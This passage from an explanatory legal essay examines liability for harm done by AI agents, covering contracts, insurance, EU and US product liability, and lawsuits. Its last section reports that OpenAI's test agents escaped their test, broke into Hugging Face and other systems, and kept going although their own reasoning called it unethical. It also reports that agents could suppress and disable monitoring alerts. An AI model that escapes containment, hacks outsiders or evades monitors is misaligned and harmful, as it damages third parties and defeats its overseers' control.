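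Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also challenges the punitive damages on appeal, saying they have no legal basis and stressing that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This confuses a party's share of responsibility for the crash, which its percentage measures, with how bad its conduct was, which punitive damages depend on. A firm could behave very badly and still be responsible for only a third of a loss. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages if it does not overturn the verdict. That would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

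The case shows that a jury can quantify a machine's contribution even when a person was obviously careless. That jury had an easier task than one in the cold-store example would, because there was one driver and one manufacturer, and both knew from the start that they were involved.

### Contracts and insurance

A court's percentages do not always determine who finally bears a loss, because firms agree in advance to shift it. They commonly use a liability cap, which limits how much a firm will pay its customer, or an indemnity, in which one firm promises to cover claims that third parties bring against the other.

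Cursor's *Terms of Service*, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) all cap liability. PocketOS may have had different terms with Railway, and it may have used Claude only through Cursor, without a contract with Anthropic. The published terms show what customers commonly accept.

| Firm | Most it will pay a customer | Terms that matter after a deletion |
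|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Six months' fees, or $100 if that is more | A customer who lets code run without review takes the risk of data loss |
| Anthropic | Twelve months' fees | No payment for lost data; the customer decides where a person should review outputs |
| Railway | Twelve months' fees, except for fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence | No payment for lost data; the customer must keep its own backups |

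If a business paid Cursor $200 a month, the cap would be $1,200. Courts do not enforce every such term, and Railway's exception for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) could matter a great deal in a bad case. In most cases, though, a customer that loses valuable data would recover very little from these firms.

A liability cap in one contract can shift part of a loss to another firm. Suppose the agent vendor is solvent after all, but its contract with the wholesaler caps its liability at $24,000. The cooperative recovers all $400,000 from the wholesaler. The vendor's 30% share is $120,000, but the wholesaler can collect only $24,000 of it. The remaining $96,000 raises the wholesaler's own loss from $160,000 to $256,000.

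The cooperative could avoid the cap by suing the vendor directly. It never agreed to the vendor's terms, and a contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it. If the vendor was careless, it owes the cooperative $120,000 or, under joint and several liability, the whole loss. The cooperative is bound only by limits it accepted, such as any in its contract with the wholesaler.

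Indemnities work in a similar way. Under Railway's agreement, a customer must cover losses from third parties' claims that result from the customer's own negligence. If the tool provider had the same term, and the wholesaler's carelessness had led to the cooperative's claim, the tool provider could pay the cooperative $80,000 and ask the wholesaler to reimburse it. If the wholesaler had no money left, the tool provider would still owe the cooperative. Anthropic promises to defend its business customers only against certain intellectual property claims, so that promise would not cover a customer whose agent deleted a client's records.

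The PocketOS case shows how these rules together can leave victims with little or no compensation. PocketOS dealt directly with Cursor and Railway, but terms like theirs would limit what it could recover. The rental businesses never accepted those terms, but they probably have no negligence claim because their loss was financial.

Insurance can provide the money, but only if the policy covers the harm. Ordinary US business liability policies cover injury and damage to physical property, and under the standard wording, electronic data is not physical property. Such a policy might pay for the cheese and the shopper's illness but not for a deleted database. Since January 2026, insurers that use standard forms from the data company Verisk have also been able to exclude harm from generative AI. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas names foreseeability and causation as the points on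 which AI challenges traditional tort law. An insurer that can't predict how courts will decide those points has a reason to exclude the risk.

An insurance exclusion, like a cap, does not bind the victim or reduce what the careless firm owes. If the agent vendor's policy excludes AI, the vendor still owes its $120,000 and must pay it from its own funds. A small vendor may not have that much, in which case it would become insolvent and either the cooperative or the other firms would bear its share.

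## Product liability when the agent is a component

If every firm in the cold-store example took reasonable care, the shopper has no claim in negligence. She may still have one in product liability, where she must prove that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. For example, if a glass bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler generally has to pay for the injury, even if it inspected its bottles as well as anyone could.

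Lawmakers and courts developed product liability rules for physical goods, and for decades it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Union now counts software as a product.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and includes software in its definition of a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this covers AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. A firm is a manufacturer if it develops software, puts its own name on someone else's product, or develops a product for its own use. The warehouse company is therefore a manufacturer as well as a deployer if it wrote its booking agent itself.

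The new rules apply to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) An agent already on sale can come under them later, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification came from an update or the system's own continued learning.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had passed theirs by late summer. Twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, but Austria's had not received a government bill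 by 4 December. These delays matter because a victim generally can't sue a private firm under a directive alone. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but some older laws may not allow it.

### Components, updates and control

A manufacturer is liable for a defect in its product even if the defect is in another firm's component, as long as the manufacturer connected the component or agreed to its connection. The maker of the defective component is liable too. In the cold-store example, the logistics agent is a product and the AI model inside it is a component. If a flaw in the model made the agent defective, the shopper could sue the agent vendor, the model developer or both. The developer would avoid liability if it proved that the defect came from how the vendor designed the agent, or if it had released the model as free and open-source software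 outside any commercial activity. In the second case, only the vendor would be liable for the model.

The wholesaler only uses the agent, so the directive doesn't make it liable for the agent's defects unless it substantially modifies the agent without the vendor's involvement or consent. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. If the vendor had sold the agent for processing invoices and the wholesaler connected it to cold stores, the wholesaler would probably become a manufacturer. If the vendor expected customers to add their own tools and instructions, ordinary additions probably would not count. Many agents are sold for almost any office task, so it may be hard to tell which changes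 their makers did not foresee.

Manufacturers of physical goods can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left their control. A software vendor can rarely use this defence, because under the directive it keeps control as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it is liable for defects that its software or updates introduce, and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

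Matthias argued that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does if no one could predict it. According to a recital in the directive, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive doesn't refute Matthias, whose argument was about moral responsibility, but it shows that a legislature can make someone pay for harm without settling who is morally responsible.

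One defence does resemble his argument. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. A vendor might say that no one could have found the combination of inputs that made its agent book a warm room. The better answer is probably that the defect was the agent's tendency to act on implausible numbers, which an ordinary test could have found. Countries may also remove this defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

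### The cheese, the agent and the wrong number

The cheese is the most obvious defective product, since people expect food not to make them ill, but the shopper may find no one liable for it. If the cooperative made the cheese, it can avoid liability by proving that the cheese was probably sound when first supplied for distribution, which probably means when the cooperative handed it to the wholesaler. The wholesaler and the shops are distributors, who become liable only if no manufacturer or importer in the EU can be identified and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of the shopper's request.

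The cooperative could fare worse if a court decided that it had only stored the cheese with the wholesaler and had not supplied it until the cheese went to the shops. Because the cheese was already dangerous by then, the cooperative would owe the shopper her $30,000, although it had done nothing wrong and had lost most of its cheese.

Danish law may treat her better. According to Reed Smith, Denmark proposes to keep a rule that requires a distributor to prove it did not make a defective product dangerous. The wholesaler would find this difficult to prove because its agent chose the warm room.

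The shopper could instead claim that the agent was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and how other products connected to it might affect it. If the vendor sold the agent for arranging food storage, people could fairly expect it not to book a room at 12°C for soft cheese because another firm's service returned a bad number. They might expect less of a general office assistant. A warning that users should check every temperature would not make an otherwise defective agent safe. The warehouse company's own failure to check the temperature would not reduce what the vendor owes her.

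The tool provider has a better defence, because its service supplied only a number and the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

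Yet the tool provider also runs software, which is a product. If a programming error changed a correct 4°C to 12°C, the software was defective, but if the software worked correctly and returned a wrong entry from a table, the fault was in the information. The shopper is equally ill in either case, and she could not tell from outside the firm which error had occurred.

The directive also counts a "related service" as a component, meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. One example in the recitals, the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, is mostly information. A service that supplies storage temperatures to a booking agent looks very similar, so the exclusion for information may be narrower than it first appears.

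However, the vendor is liable for a related service only if it supplied the service or agreed to the connection. Under the recitals, making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not count as agreement. An agent that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can call thousands of tools its vendor has never examined, and supporting MCP would probably not by itself make the vendor liable for all of them. Courts have not yet interpreted these rules, but the likely results for the shopper are as follows.

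| Cause of the wrong number | Vendor built the temperature service into the agent | Wholesaler connected the service itself |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the tool provider's software | Vendor and tool provider probably liable | Tool provider probably liable; vendor liable only if the agent should have caught the error |
| Wrong entry in the tool provider's table | Vendor and tool provider arguably liable, if the service counts as a component | Tool provider probably not liable; vendor liable only if the agent should have caught the error |

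Firms that are liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable to the shopper, and a firm that pays her can seek reimbursement from the others under national law. Firms cannot limit by contract what they owe her. They have more freedom in contracts with each other, so a vendor that uses a small company's software in its product may, for example, agree in advance not to claim from that company.

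### Proving a defect inside someone else's software

The shopper has to prove the defect, her illness and the link between them, but the directive helps her. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can require the defendant to present that evidence in a form she can understand. If the defendant refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

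The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Under the recitals, the first presumption applies to a product that cannot keep the logs the law requires. This partly solves the problem of records that never existed, but only for products that must have logging by law.

The broadest presumption applies to technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

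These rules suit a dispute with one manufacturer better than a dispute involving a chain of suppliers. They require disclosure from defendants, but leave disclosure by third parties to national law. If the shopper sues only the agent vendor, she may have no right under the directive to see the tool provider's records. She might therefore have to sue several firms to learn which one to blame. The three-year period for starting a claim doesn't run until she knows, or should know, which firm can be liable, but she normally can't start one more than ten years after the product's release, even if she still doesn't know.

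### When the victim is another firm

The cooperative can't use the directive to recover the value of its cheese. Only natural persons, meaning human beings, have a right to compensation, and the directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes. Even a farmer who owned the cheese personally couldn't recover its value under the directive, because the cheese was used solely for professional purposes.

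The directive also excludes purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive covers destroyed data only if the data is not used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS or the car rental businesses after the database deletion.

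This exclusion covers many cases involving AI agents because so many agents work for one business and deal with another. If the logistics agent ruins a family's cheese, the vendor may have to pay without proof of carelessness, but the cooperative would need a contract, proof of carelessness or some other rule of national law to recover its losses, even if it lost a thousand times as much cheese.

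The reason for the exclusion is that businesses can insure their goods and bargain over risk. But as with purely financial loss in negligence, that reason is less convincing for firms that never dealt with each other, such as the cooperative and the tool provider.

Some countries may go further than the EU's product liability directives. In 2009 the Court of Justice allowed French courts to apply similar no-fault rules to damage to professional property, because the 1985 directive did not cover such damage. The new directive likewise leaves compensation under other liability rules to national law. But a firm with suppliers and customers in several countries may have protection that depends on where it sues.

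### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped businesses as well as individuals bring claims that depend on fault, such as negligence, but it would not have made anyone liable without fault.

First, a court could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. If a firm refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. Second, a court could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. To benefit from this, the claimant generally had to establish that

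- the defendant had broken a legal duty meant to prevent that kind of harm,
- the breach had probably influenced what the system did, and
- what the system did had caused the harm.

For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose the cooperative had proved that the agent vendor broke a legal duty to test its software. The vendor might have replied that even a properly tested agent could have relied on the figure of 12°C. The court could have presumed that the breach caused the agent to rely on the figure, and left the vendor to disprove it. This presumption would have helped only after the cooperative had identified a firm at fault, which is often the hardest part when several firms are involved. A storage agent probably would not have counted as high-risk, so the cooperative could not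 have used the disclosure rule to find that firm.

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some governments and businesses had argued that the new product liability directive made a second law unnecessary, and the Commission was also trying to reduce regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, blamed pressure from industry lobbyists. The argument that one directive was enough is reasonable for injured consumers but weak for businesses, which the product liability directive doesn't protect.

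The debate has since reopened. In October 2026, Italian MEP Brando Benifei spoke with Jahangir about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among AI firms (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that MEPs are divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

### Product or service in the United States

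The United States has no equivalent federal law, and state courts disagree about software. They usually apply strict product liability to goods but not to services or ideas. In *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, the court refused to treat a book's contents as a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. In *Brocklesby v United States* (1985), an appeals court upheld strict liability for a company whose charts reproduced a faulty government landing procedure. The tool provider's number resembles such a chart more than a book, because its customers' software acts on the number without evaluating it.

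The leading decision on AI, *Garcia v Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with AI characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not ideas or expressions within it.

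Judge Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. US law usually shields a firm from liability if it supplies a sound component for someone else's product, unless the firm substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Garcia had alleged that Google did so with its models. A model developer that only sells access to thousands of vendors would be harder to hold liable.

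In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling is one trial judge's decision at an early stage of a case, and other courts may follow or ignore it.

The distinction between an app and its ideas is easier to apply to an agent that acts than to a chatbot, whose words may be what caused the damage. A request for a room at 12°C does not express an idea anyone would want to protect, and its consequences are physical. If a court treated the logistics agent as a product, the cooperative might do better in the United States than in Europe, because American product liability generally covers damage to a business's property other than the defective product itself. Like the directive, it usually excludes purely financial loss.

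Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The wholesaler in the cold-store example probably did neither, since it used the logistics agent for its intended purpose. The bill would give the shopper a clearer claim against the firms that made the agent, but not against the wholesaler that let it book storage unsupervised.

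### What a safer general-purpose agent would be

Once a court accepts that an agent is a product, it has to decide what makes an agent defective. An exploding bottle is an easy case because it differs from the bottle its maker meant to produce. Copies of a software agent are normally identical, so claimants usually have to argue that the design is defective.

Many US courts require a claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. A claimant hurt by a ladder can point to a wider base, but identifying what the developer of a general-purpose model should have done differently is harder. Training the model to question more of the numbers it receives might prevent the cheese loss but also make it question correct medical doses or refuse urgent orders. No one can predict all the effects of such a change, and the shopper is unlikely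 to be able to train another model to test them.

She doesn't necessarily have to redesign the model, though. The vendor could have made the software around it check temperatures against a range for each food, or require a person's approval for unusual bookings. Engineers can test these specific alternatives by running old bookings through the original and modified versions. Suppose the original agent gets 10 of 100,000 bookings badly wrong. With the temperature check, it gets 2 wrong but also delays 500 sound bookings. A court can compare the eight spoiled consignments avoided with the 500 delays.

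This reply is weaker when a failure depends on the model's general judgement, as when an agent told to free up disk space deletes the wrong files. A vendor can restrict dangerous actions or make them reversible, but every restriction rules out some of the uses customers bought a general-purpose agent for.

The directive avoids part of the difficulty because it doesn't require a claimant to present an alternative design. She has to prove only that the agent was less safe than the public was entitled to expect. But the public has few settled expectations about software that can both book a warehouse and write a contract. The directive also provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so she could not win just by showing that a competing agent makes fewer mistakes.

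Critics of AI liability rules also worry that the rules will slow the release of useful products. A Green member of the European Parliament, quoted by Stanciuc, replies, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." This is a good reply to the claim that software deserves an exemption because it is new. But a charger has one job, and everyone agrees that exploding is a failure. An agent may do many jobs, and an error rate that is excellent for sorting email could be unacceptable for storing food. A fairer standard would judge an agent in the uses its vendor promoted or should have expected.

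The most serious objection is that strict liability for design is less strict than it sounds. A court that weighs the cost of a temperature check against the losses it would prevent is applying something close to Learned Hand's test for negligence. With the check, the agent still gets 2 bookings in 100,000 wrong. If the court considers that rate acceptable, the agent is not defective, and the people harmed by those errors recover nothing from its maker. A court could instead treat every harmful error as a defect, as it would an exploding bottle. That would close this part of the liability gap for people like the shopper, but it would make vendors insure their customers' activities even when no better agent was possible. Neither the directive nor the AI LEAD Act clearly goes that far.

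## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Product liability mostly concerns products that a firm has sold or supplied, but an agent can do harm before that happens. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the limits of their test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. No person had told the agents to do this, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

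Two lawsuits describe the breach slightly differently. The lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, counts about 700 agents and dates the main events to 10 and 11 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to hundreds of agents and an attack lasting about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

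OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents and set them to work, so it was the model developer, agent vendor and deployer. No one had to work out whose agents they were. The lawsuits are about which law, if any, OpenAI broke.

### LASST's claim under the computer-crime statute

LASST sued in San Francisco on 29 September. It relies mainly on California's computer-crime statute, which Amazon also used against Perplexity. The statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for certain harmful code.

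Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue for damages under this statute. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A violation of almost any other law can count as an unlawful practice. For its main allegation, LASST has to prove that

- OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access,
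- it did so knowingly,
- it had no permission, and
- LASST itself lost money or property as a result.

Deciding who is responsible for the agents' actions should not be very hard. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping assistant as a tool of the customer who used it. OpenAI was running its agents itself, with no customer involved, so the same reasoning points to OpenAI. Permission is a fairly weak defence. Hugging Face lets the public download many files and upload their own, so it may have allowed some of what the agents did, but it had not invited anyone to read its confidential data.

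Knowledge is much harder to prove. Under California's penal code, a person acts knowingly if she knows the relevant facts, even if she does not know the act is illegal. The relevant fact here is that agents were entering Hugging Face's computers. If no one at OpenAI knew this until Hugging Face reported it, OpenAI did not knowingly cause the access, in the ordinary sense of "knowingly".

LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Under the usual US definition, people are wilfully blind if they believe that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May. It says that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, without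 the safeguards that restrict dangerous hacking by its public models. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok.

If these allegations are true, they are good evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could escape. They are weaker evidence that anyone suspected the agents were entering another company's computers and chose not to look. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs of escape. The two verbs describe quite different failures, because someone who ignores a sign may be wilfully blind, while someone who misses it is at most careless. (The federal anti-hacking law presents a similar obstacle, since it requires intentional access.)

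Philosophers discussing John and the treadmill also ask how specific the knowledge must be. LASST has a fair case, especially for what happened after 7 July, if OpenAI only had to know that its agents would very probably break into someone's computers, but it probably loses on this point if OpenAI had to know that they were entering Hugging Face.

LASST alleges, citing a report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written this, a court could often treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But the *Restatement* does not treat software as an agent in the legal sense, so the software's written reasoning may not count as OpenAI's knowledge. The reasoning is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI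 could have found out by monitoring its agents.

The breach also matters to the philosophical debate about blaming machines. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks require a moral agent to recognise moral reasons and respond to them in its actions. According to LASST, the agents described the moral objection to what they were doing but carried on, and none tried to notify a human. A person who did that would clearly deserve blame, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

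### LASST's own injury and the order it wants

LASST must also show that the breach harmed it. It says its staff took dozens of hours away from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach.

LASST's argument that the breach injured it by taking up staff time is stronger than it may sound. In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The court required that the response serve the organisation's existing mission and that the time be separate from preparing the lawsuit. LASST's three briefings could meet both conditions. OpenAI might reply that LASST explains AI incidents anyway, so the breach gave it work but did not injure it. The court's rule makes that reply difficult if the staff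 did have to put other projects aside.

LASST also argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, whether or not it was unlawful, because OpenAI leaves other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. It points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. LASST may not need to prove knowledge of the break-in for this claim, but California courts have used several tests of unfairness, and some involve weighing the harm from a practice against its benefits. OpenAI would surely argue that testing has large benefits.

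LASST wants legal fees and an injunction, but no damages. One order it seeks would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, including through agents. The word "knowingly" would create the same difficulty here, because if agents escaped again and OpenAI did not notice, it could say it had not violated the injunction. An order to monitor every test, or to stop a test after any escape, would be more useful because a judge could check whether OpenAI had complied.

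LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. OpenAI's spokesperson called the breach "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

### What section 1714.46 removes and what it leaves

In *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, Constantin (2026) quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST bases this on California Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot use as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

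Air Canada tried a version of this defence when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument without a special statute, and American courts might well have done the same. The section's practical effect may therefore be modest, though it spares plaintiffs from arguing the point in every case.

A defendant may still present evidence that the AI did not cause the harm, that no one could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The section also does not treat every harm an AI system causes as a legal wrong, so a plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove carelessness.

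This limit is awkward for LASST. If OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing, LASST can argue that this is the forbidden defence in different words, and that the section achieves little if a firm can plead ignorance of its own agents' acts. OpenAI can reply that this is not a defence, because the computer-crime statute requires the plaintiff to prove knowledge.

OpenAI's reading seems better. Under the other reading, a firm whose agents escaped despite great precautions would violate a statute that covers only knowing access, just as a firm that secretly ordered a break-in would. Even under OpenAI's reading, the section would prevent the company from arguing that the agents were independent actors that broke the causal link between its tests and the harm.

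A further difficulty is that the section applies only if the AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". The agents plainly harmed Hugging Face, but LASST's loss is staff time that it chose to spend afterwards, so OpenAI might argue that the section doesn't apply to LASST's suit. Hugging Face would not have this problem if it sued.

### Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by a US state over the breach. Bonta does not have to prove a knowing break-in, because his claims concern how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them.

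His first theory is public nuisance. Under California law, a nuisance is roughly something that injures health or interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Blocking a highway is an old example. The state doesn't need to show an injury of its own and can ask a court to order the responsible party to end the nuisance. But it must prove the interference is substantial and unreasonable, so the court weighs how serious the harm is against how useful the activity is.

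The closest traditional example is probably storing explosives in a city, which can be a nuisance before anything explodes because the neighbours live with the danger. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests similarly endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments.

A break-in at one company would look more like a private wrong than a public nuisance, so Bonta needs evidence of a wider danger. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's examples include the software distributor RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their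 systems. These incidents make the public nuisance claim more plausible, but not every loss of control was necessarily an attack on outsiders. In one case, the agents gained control of important systems inside OpenAI.

OpenAI could reply that the tests are useful, since a developer can hardly find out whether a model can hack without letting it try. This is a good defence of testing, but not of continuing to test after agents have escaped. OpenAI might then say that it has fixed the problem, so a court has nothing left to stop. Its spokesperson says it has strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. But according to Boone, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

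Courts have also disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint they knew was dangerous for use inside homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to an opioid manufacturer, partly because manufacturers generally don't control a product after selling it.

The objection about control has some force against Florida's June 2026 suit. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a public nuisance claim over ChatGPT, which customers use for their own purposes. The objection has less force in California's case, because OpenAI had not given its experimental agents to anyone. In this respect, unsafe testing fits the older idea of a nuisance better than a product does.

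Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", even though he says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible because OpenAI may have been able to predict that its agents might attack someone, but not that they would choose Hugging Face. Bonta treats unpredictability as a reason why OpenAI should have contained its agents better, which is essentially the tracing reply to Matthias's view that unpredictability leaves no one responsible for what a machine does. If OpenAI did resume the tests after an escape, that decision is an obvious earlier choice to blame it for.

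### The claim that OpenAI misled the public

Bonta also claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading its customers and the public. He says OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but failed to follow its own policies. A state that brings such a claim generally has to prove that the statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone relied on them or that the company meant to deceive.

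The claim will depend on what OpenAI said. Courts usually regard a general statement that a company takes safety seriously as too vague to mislead anyone. A promise of constant oversight is more specific, and the state could compare it with OpenAI's records of the tests. That would be easier than proving what anyone at OpenAI knew about Hugging Face. But even if the state won this claim outright, it would establish only that OpenAI described its tests inaccurately, not that OpenAI had legally wronged Hugging Face.

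The state wants an injunction, any profits from the unlawful practices and the return of money that people lost through them. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. If each misleading communication counted, the total could be far higher. California courts counted that way in a case about Johnson & Johnson's surgical mesh and imposed penalties of about $302 million.

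OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers have recognised. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a poor legal defence because a whole industry can be careless, as the court found in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*. The response may even help the state, since a problem that every major lab had identified before July would have been foreseeable to OpenAI.

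The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach and commissioned an independent one, and LASST's complaint draws heavily on both. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses it of repeatedly obstructing his investigations. A company in OpenAI's position has reason to be careful about disclosure, because anything it publishes voluntarily can become evidence against it.

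### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face is unlikely to receive much, if anything, from either suit. Penalties go to public funds, and restitution under the Unfair Competition Law normally returns money the defendant acquired from the victim, which makes it a poor fit for a break-in. Hugging Face could bring its own claim under the computer-crime statute.

| | LASST's suit | California's suit | Possible suit by Hugging Face |
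|---|---|---|---|
| **Main legal basis** | Computer-crime statute, through the Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law | Computer-crime statute |
| **Plaintiff's own loss** | Staff time | Not required | Damage or loss from the break-in |
| **Money it could bring** | Legal fees | Penalties, profits and restitution | Compensation and legal fees |
| **Main weakness** | OpenAI's knowledge | Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance | OpenAI's knowledge |

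That statute lets an owner recover the reasonable cost of checking what an intruder altered or damaged. This would help Hugging Face because much of its loss is probably staff time and investigation costs, which might count as purely financial loss in a negligence claim. The owner generally has three years to sue, so Hugging Face may have until at least 2029.

As of early October, Hugging Face had not sued. Whitmer called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and referred to "structural reasons" for its inaction. One possible reason is that its business depends on good relations with companies that release AI models, including OpenAI. A lawsuit would also be slow and expensive, with a serious risk of losing on the question of knowledge.

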